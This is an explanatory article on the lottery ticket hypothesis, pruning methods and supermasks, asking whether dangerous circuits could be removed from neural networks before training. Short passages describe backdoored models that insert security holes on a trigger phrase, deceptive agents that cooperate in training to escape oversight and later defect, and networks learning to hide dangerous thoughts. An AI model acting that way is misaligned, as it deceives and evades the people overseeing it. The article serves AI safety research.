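# The lottery ticket hypothesis and the removal of dangerous sub-networks before training

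## The question and the terms it uses

The lottery ticket hypothesis is a claim about artificial neural networks, the programs behind today's image classifiers and language models. Before training, such a network is a large collection of random numbers. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that this collection contains a much smaller network, which they called a winning ticket, that would perform as well as the whole if trained on its own. They were interested in reducing the computation needed for training, but their idea also raises the possibility that harmful parts of a network, like useful ones, are present before training.

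*Current themes in mechanistic interpretability research*, published on 16 November 2022, summarises conversations between the interpretability team at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network computes by studying its internal parts. In a three-sentence entry on lottery tickets, the team suggested that dangerous circuits might exist in networks at initialisation, before any training, and asked whether there is a safe way to remove them, for example "without running the network even once". The team listed this as an open question, not a plan, and the entry gives no mechanism and no example of a dangerous circuit. The team also warned that the summary might not represent the views of the people consulted.

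Removing dangerous sub-networks before training is still attractive, because a network that nobody has run has done no harm. The same summary warns that putting interpretability tools into the training objective too early could teach networks to hide dangerous thoughts. An inspection that ends before training begins would avoid that problem.

Robert Kirk thought, in a comment, that the step from lottery tickets to removing dangerous circuits looked like a non-sequitur. He guessed that the team saw a link because tickets also involve removing parts of a network at the start. But he pointed out that people learn which parts to remove only by getting to the end of training. Frankle and Carbin's procedure supports his point. They give a network random weights, train it, delete the weights that ended up smallest, and reset the rest to their original random values. The ticket therefore consists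 of initial weights, but finding it requires training. Kirk saw other uses for the hypothesis. Tickets have fewer connections, so they might be easier to interpret, and their existence might help explain which circuits emerge during training.

His objection still largely holds. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) call finding tickets before training highly non-trivial and say progress towards a practical method has been limited. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, did find tickets with much less computation. On a small image classifier stripped to 1.44% of its weights, their search reached 80.26% accuracy with about a tenth of the computation of the slow method, which reached 80.90%. But the search needs training images, and in that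 comparison it started from weights that had already gone through seven and a half passes over the training set, rather than from the initial weights.

The step has a second gap, which Kirk did not spell out. A search for tickets finds weights that are enough for a task somebody has chosen and can score, but a dangerous circuit, almost by definition, does something nobody chose to score.

### A network small enough to work out by hand

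A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that multiplies whatever travels along it. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two units in the middle, h₁ and h₂, and one output, y:

h₁ = max(0, 0.6x₁ − 0.8x₂)
h₂ = max(0, −0.5x₁ + 0.9x₂)
y = 0.5h₁ + 0.7h₂

The six weights are 0.6, −0.8, −0.5, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. Suppose a random number generator produced them. Both the draw and the resulting weights are called the initialisation. The max(0, …) means that a middle unit outputs 0 when its total is negative. Computing y from a pair of inputs is called a forward pass, or running the network.

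Training changes the weights. Suppose the right answer for the input (1, 1) is 1. The forward pass gives h₁ = 0, h₂ = 0.4 and y = 0.28, which is too low. Gradient descent, the standard training method, computes how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then adjusts the weights by a small step to reduce the error. Raising the last weight from 0.7 to 0.8, for example, would raise the output to 0.32. This example doesn't change the three weights attached to h₁, because h₁ is inactive. Real training repeats such steps many thousands of times over many examples.

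Pruning means removing weights, in practice by setting them to zero. A mask is a list with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight removed. In Frankle and Carbin's notation, the initial weights are θ₀, the mask is m, and the pruned network is f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The remaining weights form a sub-network, and the share of weights removed is its sparsity. The mask (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0), for example, keeps only the weights 0.6 and 0.5 and removes the other four, so the sparsity is four sixths, or 67%.

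| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁, full network | h₂, full network | Output, full network | Output, masked network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The masked network detects the first input, outputting 0.30 whenever x₁ is on and 0 otherwise. Masking set some weights to zero and left the others unchanged, and no training has taken place.

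The random network contains the detector in the sense that a mask can uncover it, but the middle columns show that neither h₁ nor h₂ follows the first input in the full network. The unit h₁ outputs zero when both inputs are on, and it behaves as a detector only after the mask has cut its link to x₂. *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, an overview written for alignment researchers, reports this objection from John Wentworth, who used dog recognition as his example. The sub-network recognises dogs only once everything else is disconnected, so in his view much of the result comes from the pruning, and there is no particular reason to expect gradient descent to find and strengthen those neurons. On the input (1, 1), for example, the masked toy network relies on two weights that gradient descent on the full network does not change.

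A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation while the rest of the network is still connected. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* describes circuits as sparse subgraphs of a model that capture specific aspects of its behaviour. In a trained model, a good circuit should also work when isolated, and *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) lists performing as well as the original model as an ideal property of a circuit. In a random network, a part can easily meet one of these conditions without the other, as the table shows. Conjecture's question was about circuits, whereas the lottery ticket experiments are about sub-networks.

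### What a method may look at

Few pruning methods meet the strict requirement of working "without running the network even once". Pruning at initialisation means choosing which weights to remove before any training. Methods generally score every weight, then mask those with the lowest scores. Whether a method meets the requirement depends on where the scores come from.

A weight-only method chooses what to prune from the weights alone, and the simplest one scores each weight by its magnitude. At 67% sparsity, this method keeps the toy network's −0.8 and 0.9, which are both in the first layer. It removes both connections to the output, so the output is zero for every input and training cannot change that. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, call this failure layer-collapse and also found it in large image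 classifiers.

Their own method, SynFlow, is data-free, meaning that it needs no real data. It makes all the weights positive, feeds a 1 into every input, and scores each weight by how much of the resulting output flows through it. It then removes the lowest-scoring weights, recomputes the scores, and repeats, a hundred times in their experiments. The toy network has four paths from input to output, with strengths 0.30, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.63. When SynFlow removes one weight at a time, it ends with the strongest path, whose weights are 0.9 and 0.7. This sub-network can be trained, but it detects the second input. The first-input detector was on the weakest path, and the first weight SynFlow removed belonged to it.

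Other methods need a batch of real data. SNIP scores weights using the gradient of the training loss, and GraSP is designed to preserve the flow of gradients through the network. Tanaka and colleagues count 1,000 passes for each method on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, and 10,000 on the much larger ImageNet.

Read literally, Conjecture's phrase covers only weight-only methods, while a looser reading, "before any training", includes all the others. The distinction is not always sharp, since SynFlow's scores for a plain network like the toy one can be computed by multiplying the weights together. SynFlow's success at keeping networks trainable only weakly supports early removal on either reading, because the method doesn't require information about what the network is for. Someone who wants to delete the first-input detector in particular must first specify that the first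 input is the one that matters, using either examples or a description of the offending weights.

### What "dangerous" could mean

The 2022 entry does not define "dangerous". The word could refer to at least three things, and random weights more plausibly contain some of them than others.

The clearest case is a harmful capability, such as being able to help somebody make a pathogen or break into a computer system. Much of this capability is knowledge about the world, which has to come from the training data. The random initial weights might make that knowledge easier or harder to acquire, but they can hardly contain it.

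A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. A coding model with a backdoor might write sound programs until a request contains a certain phrase, and then insert a security hole. People usually create backdoors deliberately, by tampering with the training data or the weights. Randomly initialised weights are therefore unlikely to contain one, but a starting network from an untrusted supplier might.

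The third meaning is a deceptive agent, a computation that scores well in training while pursuing another aim that it would act on elsewhere. Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, describes the fully developed version, in which a model with the wrong goals comes to understand its situation, cooperates during training to escape oversight later, and then defects. Wheaton thinks this is very unlikely to arise by default. Of the three meanings, this is the one for which the worry about initial weights is best supported, since deception in this sense is a general strategy and not a store of facts, and Abram Demski argued in 2021 that a large enough random network might already contain it. It is also the hardest of the three to test for, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both behave well in training.

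### Four conditions for early removal

Whichever meaning one picks, removing the danger before training can work only if four things hold.

1. The later behaviour traces back to particular initial weights. The obvious rival cause is the data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems, and found that discussion of AI contributes to misalignment. An experiment that varies the text does not measure how much the initial draw contributes. It does show that some of the cause arrives after the moment when an early mask would have to be chosen.

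2. Somebody can tell those weights apart before training. Trying every mask is hopeless: six weights allow 64 masks, but the smallest network in Frankle and Carbin's study has about 266,000 weights, and each additional weight doubles the count. Scoring weights singly is quick, but Arora and Teuscher point out that the usual gradient-based scores treat each removal as independent, although weights depend heavily on one another. In the toy network the 0.6 and the 0.5 make a detector together, and neither is remarkable alone.

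3. Once the weights are gone, the behaviour does not form elsewhere. Gradient descent will still be at work on everything that remains, with the same data and the same objective. *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) sets out two rival pictures for trained language models. If a small, identifiable set of features represents a behaviour, editing can remove it. If the behaviour is spread across many interacting neurons, the network may rebuild it after the cut, which the paper terms functional regeneration. An untrained network has all of its learning still ahead of it, so it has more opportunity to rebuild, not less.

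4. The network still learns what is wanted. Deleting every weight would satisfy the third condition perfectly. Short of that, layer-collapse can leave a network that cannot learn at all, and Frankle and Carbin found that networks thinned at random learn more slowly and end up less accurate the more weights they lose. A mask that touches very few weights would probably do little damage, unless the wanted and the unwanted behaviour grow out of the same ones.

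The last two conditions are hard to meet together. A network can lose some of its initial weights and still learn its task because gradient descent finds another way to the same result with the weights that are left. The network can learn the unwanted behaviour in the same way. Early removal therefore works only if some weights are necessary for the dangerous behaviour but for nothing else.

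## Sub-networks that can be trained alone: the lottery ticket hypothesis

Engineers have long known that they can remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights with little or no loss of accuracy. But when researchers gave the remaining network new random weights and trained it again, it usually learned slowly and ended up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin found that resetting the remaining weights to the values they had before training avoids this problem.

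Their hypothesis generalises from this. A dense network, meaning one with no weights removed, contains a sub-network that can match its test accuracy when trained alone from its original initial weights, in at most as many training steps. Test accuracy is the share of unseen examples that a network gets right. In symbols, suppose the full network f(x; θ₀) does best on held-out validation data at step j, and has test accuracy a at that point. The masked network f(x; m ⊙ θ₀), trained with the mask fixed, does best at step j′ with accuracy a′. The hypothesis is that a mask m exists for which

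j′ ≤ j,  a′ ≥ a  and  ‖m‖₀ ≪ |θ|

where ‖m‖₀ is the number of ones in the mask and |θ| is the number of weights in the full network.

The hypothesis is only that such a mask exists. A mask could meet all three conditions and still be impossible to find before training, and there could be thousands of such masks. The full network might also make no use of the sub-network when all the weights train together.

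### Iterative magnitude pruning

Frankle and Carbin found their smallest tickets by repeating the cycle of training, deleting and resetting, which later work calls iterative magnitude pruning. Each round removes the 20% of remaining weights with the smallest magnitude and resets the rest to θ₀ for the next round. After n rounds, 0.8ⁿ of the weights remain, which is 51.2% after three rounds, 21.0% after seven and 3.5% after fifteen. Frankle and Carbin's figures for their smallest network are slightly higher, at 51.3%, 21.1% and 3.6%, because they pruned the connections to the output at half the rate. That network starts with about 266,000 weights, so a 3.6% ticket has roughly 9,500. Finding the ticket takes fifteen complete training runs, and testing it takes a sixteenth.

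A version that takes less compute trains the network once and prunes all the selected weights in one step. It also produced winning tickets, but the iterative version found smaller ones that learned faster.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the authors used LeNet, a plain network with two middle layers of 300 and 100 units. They measured learning speed by the training step at which validation loss was lowest. With 21.1% of the weights left, that step came 38% earlier than in the full network. Accuracy rose by a little over 0.3 percentage points with 13.5% of the weights left, then fell back to the full network's level at 3.6%.

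To test whether these gains came from the mask alone, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask and drew new random values for the surviving weights, three times for each of five tickets. The redrawn networks learned more slowly as more weights were removed. With 21% of the weights remaining, a ticket with its original values reached its lowest validation loss 2.51 times as fast as a redrawn one and was half a percentage point more accurate. The redrawn networks fell below the full network's accuracy at 21.1% of the weights, while the original tickets did so only at 2.9%. On this small task, the original values matter as well as the mask.

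The effects were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Frankle and Carbin used three networks with two, four and six convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image. The best tickets learned 3.5, 3.5 and 2.5 times as fast as the full networks, and accuracy improved by up to 3.4, 3.5 and 3.3 percentage points. All three networks stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of the weights were left. The control results were less clear-cut. At moderate sparsity, redrawing the weights left accuracy steady or raised it in the two smaller networks, so the mask brings some benefit by itself.

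A winning ticket at initialisation is a good place to start learning a task but may be unable to perform it. (Supermasks, which make an untrained network perform a task without changing its weights, are a separate finding.) Frankle and Carbin checked whether the ticket's initial weights were already close to their trained values, and found that they moved further during training than the other weights did. An inspector who perfectly isolated a dangerous ticket before training might therefore see no dangerous behaviour in it.

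### Why larger networks needed rewinding

With this procedure, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets in the deeper image classifiers they tried at the usual learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. They found tickets only when they lowered the rate or raised it gradually at the start of training.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, linked the failures to the randomness of training. A training program shows the examples to a network in random order, and often crops or flips each image at random. Two runs from identical initial weights therefore take different paths. Frankle and colleagues asked whether the paths end in the same place.

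To measure instability, they trained a network up to step k, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and image alterations, giving final weights W₁ and W₂. They then measured the error of in-between networks with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for 30 evenly spaced values of α from 0 to 1. Instability is the highest error along this line minus the average error of the two endpoints. They called a network stable when its instability, averaged over nine combinations of initial weights and data orders, was less than 2 percentage points.

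If both copies have settled in the same valley of low error, the networks on the line between them should work about as well as the copies do, but if a ridge of high error separates them, averaging two good networks gives a bad one. For every full network except LeNet, copies made at initialisation had such a ridge between them. A trained ResNet-20, for example, misclassifies about 8% of CIFAR-10 test images, but at the worst point on the line the error was near the 90% expected from random guessing among ten classes.

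Frankle and colleagues then ran the same test on pruned sub-networks, at the highest sparsity where they could find a successful one. The gap in the table below is how far each sub-network, reset all the way to initialisation, fell short of the full network.

| Network and data | Accuracy gap after reset to initialisation | Full network becomes stable | Sub-network becomes stable |
|---|---|---|---|
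| LeNet, MNIST | 0.1 points | at initialisation | at initialisation |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 3.2 points | 3% into training | 0.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 2.8 points | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2.4 points | 20% | 5.5% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 2.4 points | 16% | 3.5% |

In the four larger networks, the original initial values gave almost no advantage. The VGG-16 sub-networks reached 90.9% accuracy with the original values and 91.0% with redrawn ones, compared with 93.7% for the full network. The versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 with gentler learning rates, on which pruning had worked, were stable from the start. This strengthens the evidence for a link between stability and success, because Frankle and Carbin had chosen those learning rates only to make tickets appear.

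Rewinding follows the same procedure but resets the surviving weights to their values at step k, early in training, instead of to θ₀. The sub-networks began to match the full networks at nearly the same k at which they became stable. Because the weights at step k are no longer random, Frankle and colleagues called these "matching sub-networks" instead of "winning tickets".

Larger batches can also provide stability, because using more examples in each gradient step makes the step less random. In *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) increased the batch size and still reset the weights to their values at initialisation. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and the conventional batch size of 128, the original weights did no better than redrawn ones. A batch size of 512 was borderline, and at 1,024 and 2,048 they found tickets at initialisation. They suspect that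 all networks contain tickets, and that the search is at fault when it doesn't find them.

These sub-networks may exist at initialization, as the hypothesis claims. But with ordinary training settings, iterative magnitude pruning found successful ones in these larger classifiers only after roughly 1% to 6% of training. Someone who wants to remove a sub-network before training starts does not have the weights from that point.

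### Many tickets in the same initial weights

The phrase "the winning ticket" suggests that a network's initial weights contain only one, which would at least give an inspector a fixed target. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, tested this by running the pruning procedure five times from each of five sets of initial weights, letting the randomness in training vary between runs. They used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (a set of clothing images), and a larger ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

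The tickets overlapped about as much as random masks of the same size would. If five independent random masks each kept half the weights, a weight in one of them would be in the other four with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, and about 3% of all weights would be in none. Grosse and Backes found that all five tickets shared roughly 7 to 10% of their weights in the Fashion-MNIST network, with similar figures for the other networks, and that 2 to 3% of weights were in no ticket. After the third round of pruning, the five tickets had no weights in common.

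Some of their smallest masks had already lost accuracy, so they aren't winning tickets in the strict sense. This objection doesn't apply to the half-size masks, which came from the stage where the networks performed well. Different tickets also produced different outputs, so they weren't just the same network with the units in each layer reordered, which would change the mask but not what the network computes.

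The initial weights did have some influence. When Grosse and Backes partly fixed the randomness of training, tickets from the same initial weights overlapped more than would be expected by chance, even when the networks had trained on different datasets. In ordinary training, the randomness seems to hide this influence.

This makes early removal less likely to work if dangerous capabilities behave like ordinary tasks. Two unrelated tickets that each keep 10% of the network's weights share about a tenth of their weights, so deleting one leaves about nine tenths of the other. The overlap figures are only indirect evidence, because a ticket that loses a tenth of its weights may still fail. A direct test would delete one ticket from the initial weights, train the rest, and check whether the ability still appears.

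### Tickets relearn a solution that training already found

In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) examined what the many successful masks have in common. They compared tickets with the "pruning solution", the trained and pruned network that had supplied their mask. They used a convolutional version of LeNet on MNIST with 95% of its weights removed, and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with 80% removed and the rest rewound to their values at an early training step.

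The LeNet tickets started about a fifth closer to the pruning solution than networks with the same mask and random weights, with average distances of 13.6 and 17.5. After training, the tickets were less than a third as far from it as the other networks. On ImageNet, the distances after training were 39 for tickets and 216 for networks with random starting weights. A ridge of high error separated the pruning solution from the networks trained from random weights, but not from the trained tickets.

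The tickets also made nearly the same predictions as the pruning solution. On ImageNet, Evci and colleagues found that a ticket's predictions differed from the pruning solution's on 9.4% of images, compared with 20.3% for networks trained from random weights and 16.2% for other pruned networks from separate training runs. Averaging the predictions of several networks usually raises accuracy because their mistakes differ. Averaging five tickets added only 0.54 points, while averaging five networks trained from random weights added 2.89.

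Closeness to the old solution doesn't prove that returning to it makes a ticket succeed, because both might happen whenever training is stable. Maene and colleagues tested the causal claim by preventing the return. They ran iterative magnitude pruning with large batches, where it normally works, and added a penalty to the training objective based on the average squared cosine similarity between the current weights and the solutions from all earlier rounds. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, so the penalty pushed each round towards an unrelated solution.

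With the penalty in place, the procedure no longer found tickets, and performance dropped to that of redrawn weights. The penalty had no noticeable effect on the redrawn networks, so it is unlikely to have hampered training in general. When the penalty applied only to similarity with the most recent solution, the network returned to the one before it. Rewarding similarity to earlier solutions instead produced tickets at small batch sizes, though these performed somewhat worse than those from rewinding.

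Maene and colleagues qualified one of Evci and colleagues' claims, finding that consecutive rounds of pruning ended in the same valley only at medium sparsity. When the network had lost very few or very many of its weights, a ridge separated the solutions from consecutive rounds, although they were still much more alike than those of redrawn networks.

These results strengthen Kirk's objection that people learn which parts to remove only by training the network. Maene and colleagues doubt that anyone can generate tickets without knowing a dense solution. Their experiments don't rule out some other method, but they remove a reason for optimism about finding one, because the success of tickets no longer shows that the untrained network has a recognisable good part.

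### The conjecture that training selects a winner

Frankle and Carbin also conjectured that gradient descent "seeks out and trains" a well-initialised sub-network, and that larger networks are easier to train because they have more candidate sub-networks. They called this conjecture untested. It is separate from the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is only that some sub-network would succeed if it were trained alone.

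Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, argue that much of the field has confused the two. They collected about 40 passages from papers, lecture slides and blogs that use the lottery to explain why large networks learn. In one, from a 2020 forum post, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a random network as already having a sub-network that is decent at the task, which training reinforces while damping the rest. He later added doubts about this reading. The worry about dangerous sub-networks depends in large part on that picture. If training picks out a winning sub-network that was there from the start, a dangerous one may be there too, and removing it before training might prevent the danger.

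Martinelli and colleagues could test whether neural networks share two features of a real lottery. A winning ticket is enough to win, whatever other tickets one holds. The chance of winning also grows predictably with the number of tickets, because each is close to an independent draw.

To test whether a winning ticket is enough, they trained small "student" networks to imitate a fixed "teacher" network with four middle neurons. A student with four neurons can copy the teacher perfectly, so success is unambiguous. Out of 100 random starts, 7 succeeded, and these became the winning tickets. They then placed each ticket's initial weights in a student with one extra neuron, and gave that neuron 30 different sets of random weights. If a winning ticket were enough, every run would have succeeded, but only about 65% did.

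These networks are tiny, so the authors also tried one of Frankle and Carbin's own, the CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional layers. They found tickets by iterative magnitude pruning and then restored some of the removed connections. Before training, they tuned the restored weights to make the ticket's first gradient point as nearly as possible in the opposite direction from the one it would have had alone. They then trained the network as normal. The tickets lost accuracy at all but the most extreme sparsities, where the added capacity seems to have made up for the disruption.

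When the restored connections had ordinary random weights, however, the tickets did as well as before or slightly better. Martinelli and colleagues reply that one counterexample refutes a general rule, and that the random case doesn't establish one. This is logically correct, but the random case is more relevant to people who train networks, because they don't choose the surrounding weights to interfere with a ticket. The CIFAR-10 experiment therefore shows that the surrounding connections can harm a ticket's performance, but not how often they do so in practice. The four-neuron result is better evidence of ordinary interference, though it comes from a much simpler task.

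The scaling test went more clearly against the conjecture. A student with m neurons contains "m choose 4" groups of four, which is 1 group for four neurons, 5 for five, 15 for six and 35 for seven. If each group were an independent draw that failed with probability p, the whole network would fail with probability at most p raised to the number of groups. If p were 0.9, for example, this limit would drop from 90% to 59%, 21% and 2.5% as the student grew from four neurons to seven. Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,000 students at each width and found that failures became rarer, but far more slowly than this calculation predicts from the measured failure rate at width four. Counting sub-networks by their connections makes the predicted drop even steeper and the mismatch worse.

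The draws are not independent, because every neuron belongs to many groups and has the same weights in each. Even groups with no neuron in common affect each other, since they all feed the same output and every group's gradients depend on the error there. The authors found two less literal ways of counting that come closer to the measured failure rates, which fell between the two predictions. One counts only groups that share no neurons, and the other treats single neurons as the tickets.

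Martinelli and colleagues use the weights that pruning removes to explain why the hypothesis holds up when the conjecture doesn't. A full network succeeds only if its useful part reaches a solution and the rest of its weights settle where they do no harm. Pruning after training selects cases in which both have already happened, then removes the harmless part. The conjecture fails because it considers only whether the useful part reaches a solution.

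A sub-network's behaviour when trained alone is therefore an unreliable guide for early removal, because it may behave differently inside the full network. Even a test that perfectly identified which sub-networks become dangerous when trained alone could flag some that the surrounding weights would have kept from becoming dangerous. It could also miss dangers that arise only when parts of the network interact.

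### Another explanation for the success of large networks

Martinelli and colleagues propose escape dimensions as an alternative to the lottery explanation. The possible settings of a network's weights can be thought of as points in a landscape whose height is the training error. A small network can get stuck in a local minimum, where every small change increases the error even though better settings exist elsewhere. Adding a neuron gives the network new directions to move in, some of which may lead downhill.

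The toy network from earlier shows how this can happen. Its unit h₂ has an output weight of 0.7. If we replace it with two identical copies whose output weights are 0.35 each, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. But training can now change the two copies in different ways, which isn't possible with a single unit. In 2000 Fukumizu and Amari proved, for networks with one middle layer and one output, that splitting a neuron in this way turns local minima of the smaller network into mostly saddle points of the larger one. At a saddle point the slope is zero, but the loss falls in at least one direction. Later work extended the result to deeper networks.

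Martinelli and colleagues illustrate it with a three-neuron student that got stuck while imitating a four-neuron teacher. They split one of the student's neurons in two at the start and trained the larger student. It followed nearly the same path as the smaller student until it neared the point where that one had stopped. There the two copies of the neuron separated, and the larger student went on to match the teacher.

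The theory behind this is firmer than the one behind the lottery picture, but it also has gaps. Some flat regions around the old minima, called saddles, can still slow or trap training. The authors cite a count in which perfect solutions outnumber these saddles once a network is about one and a half times as wide as its task requires. They warn that the count doesn't give the probability of reaching a solution. They also set aside how well large networks handle new data.

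If escape dimensions are the right explanation, early removal looks harder in large networks, because extra width gives training more ways to reach a low error, including ways that avoid whatever a mask has blocked.

The main alternative that Martinelli and colleagues discuss, which its proponents call the neural race reduction, keeps some of the competition. Parts of a network race to learn a feature of the data, and the winner's output weights grow. Pinson (2026) connected this race with Frankle and Carbin's conjecture by treating single units as the competing parts. The analysis assumes that initial weights are very small and that the set of examples activating each unit stays the same over the period studied. Martinelli and colleagues accept that lottery-like behaviour may occur in such settings, where units barely affect one another. But they deny that it is general, and regard the conditions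 under which it holds as an open problem.

### Language models

The experiments above all used image classifiers or small artificial tasks, and the evidence about language models is older and more limited. In May 2026, Martinelli and colleagues listed sixteen works that confirmed the hypothesis or extended it to new settings, the most recent from 2022. One is a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues on BERT, an early language model. Their sub-networks started from pre-trained weights, which a long training run on text had already shaped. Such tickets may be useful for adapting a model to a new task, but they reveal little about the model's random initial weights.

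Repeating the original experiment on a current language model would mean pre-training it from scratch once per round, or fifteen times to prune it to about 3.6% of its weights. The claim that the language models of 2025 and 2026 contain a winning ticket at initialisation is therefore mostly an extrapolation from much smaller networks. There is reason for caution, because in classifiers trained on ImageNet under ordinary settings, successful sub-networks appeared only after training had begun.

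## Sub-networks that work without training

A winning ticket must be trained before it can do its task, whereas a supermask lets an untrained network do it. Zhou, Lan and colleagues introduced the term in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019). Supermasks seem to be the most direct support for the worry about dangerous circuits at initialisation, because if random weights can already classify images, perhaps they can already do something harmful. How much support they give depends on whether the ability comes from the random weights or from the mask.

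### Supermasks

Zhou and colleagues found supermasks while studying why it helps to set deleted weights to zero. When they froze the deleted weights at their initial random values instead, the networks did clearly worse except at high sparsity. They suspected that the weights with the smallest final values are mostly ones that training was moving towards zero, so setting them to zero moves them further in the same direction. To check, they zeroed a deleted weight only if training had moved it towards zero, and froze the other deleted weights at their initial values. This worked as well as the standard procedure at low sparsity and better at high sparsity.

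A mask alone might then make an untrained network useful. The team trained a network on the MNIST digits, made a mask from its largest final weights, restored the original random weights, and tested the masked network without training it again. It classified nearly 40% of the digits correctly. With no mask or a random mask, the untrained network gets about 10%, the same as random guessing. A stricter mask, which favoured weights that ended up large without changing sign, raised accuracy to 80% on MNIST and reached 24% on the CIFAR-10 photographs.

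Zhou and colleagues got the paper's higher headline figures, 86% and 41%, by replacing each weight with a constant of the same sign. They used one constant per layer, so the random draw supplied only the signs. The relevant figures for what the drawn weights themselves can do are 80% and 24%.

All these masks came from a complete training run. The team also learned masks directly, by giving each weight an adjustable probability of being kept. At every step the program drew a random mask accordingly, and gradient descent adjusted the probabilities while the weights stayed frozen. The table shows the accuracy of the best masks, in percent.

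| Network and data | Mask from a training run | Same, with signed constants | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled weights | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 79.3 | 86.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| Four convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 39.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| Six convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 41.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

Rescaling multiplies all the weights in a layer by the same factor to make up for those the mask removes. With rescaling, learning a mask for MNIST worked as well as learning the weights. The sub-network works "without training" only in the sense that its weights are untrained, because the mask was trained on the same labelled images.

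### The edge-popup algorithm

Drawing a new mask at every step makes the gradients noisy. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) removed this source of noise with an algorithm called edge-popup (an edge is a connection between two units).

1. Give every weight a score in addition to its random value.
2. In each layer, keep the k% of weights with the highest scores, mask the rest, and run the network on a batch of training images.
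3. For each connection from a unit u to a unit v, change the score by −α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z. Here α is the learning rate, L is the loss, I is the total input to v, w is the connection's weight and Z is the output of u.
4. Choose the top k% again and repeat. The weights never change.

The product w · Z is the signal that the connection carries, or would carry if it were not masked. The score rises when that signal would push v in the direction that lowers the loss. A weight is either in the top k% or out of it, so a tiny change in its score usually leaves the mask unchanged, and the true gradient is then zero. Edge-popup therefore calculates the update in step 3 as if the score multiplied the signal directly. Masked connections receive updates too, so they can return later.

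The toy network can illustrate one step. Suppose the algorithm keeps half the weights in each layer, and has so far chosen −0.5 and 0.9, which both lead into h₂, and the output weight 0.7. For the input (1, 1) the output is 0.28, and the right answer is 1. If the loss is half the squared error, its derivative with respect to the input of h₂ is −0.72 × 0.7, or −0.504. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score of the weight 0.9 rises by about 0.045 and the score of −0.5 falls by about 0.025. Once the score of −0.5 is lower than that of a masked weight in the same layer, the algorithm swaps the two weights. This raises the output to 0.63 and reduces the error, although every weight keeps its initial value. Ramanujan and colleagues prove that a swap like this lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough and the rest of the sub-network stays the same.

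Edge-popup found a sub-network with 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet inside a Wide ResNet-50, an image classifier with 69 million random weights. The sub-network kept 30% of them, or 20.6 million. A ResNet-34 with 21.8 million trained weights has the same accuracy, while ordinary training of the full Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%. The sub-network's weights had random signs but only one magnitude per layer. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution instead, as is common in practice, lowered the accuracy to 67.95%. The search for each mask took 100 passes over the training images.

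Accuracy was highest when the algorithm kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and the output became random again as the share approached 100%. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when the algorithm keeps half the weights. Widening the network while keeping the same number of weights also improved accuracy, which fits this explanation because a wider network has more possible masks.

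Edge-popup doesn't always come this close to ordinary training. *Towards Scalable Lottery Ticket Networks using Genetic Algorithms* (2025) tested it with several ways of drawing the initial weights, and edge-popup's mean accuracy was noticeably below that of trained weights on every dataset compared.

### Why sums of random numbers are enough

Ramanujan and colleagues also conjectured that any sufficiently large random network contains an untrained sub-network as accurate as a trained one. They reasoned that each sub-network has a tiny but non-zero chance q of being close enough to a given good network. If there are S sub-networks, the chance that none is close enough is roughly (1 − q)ˢ, which approaches zero as the network widens. This is only an intuition, partly because sub-networks share weights and so are not independent. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and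 colleagues, 2020) first proved what is now called the strong lottery ticket hypothesis.

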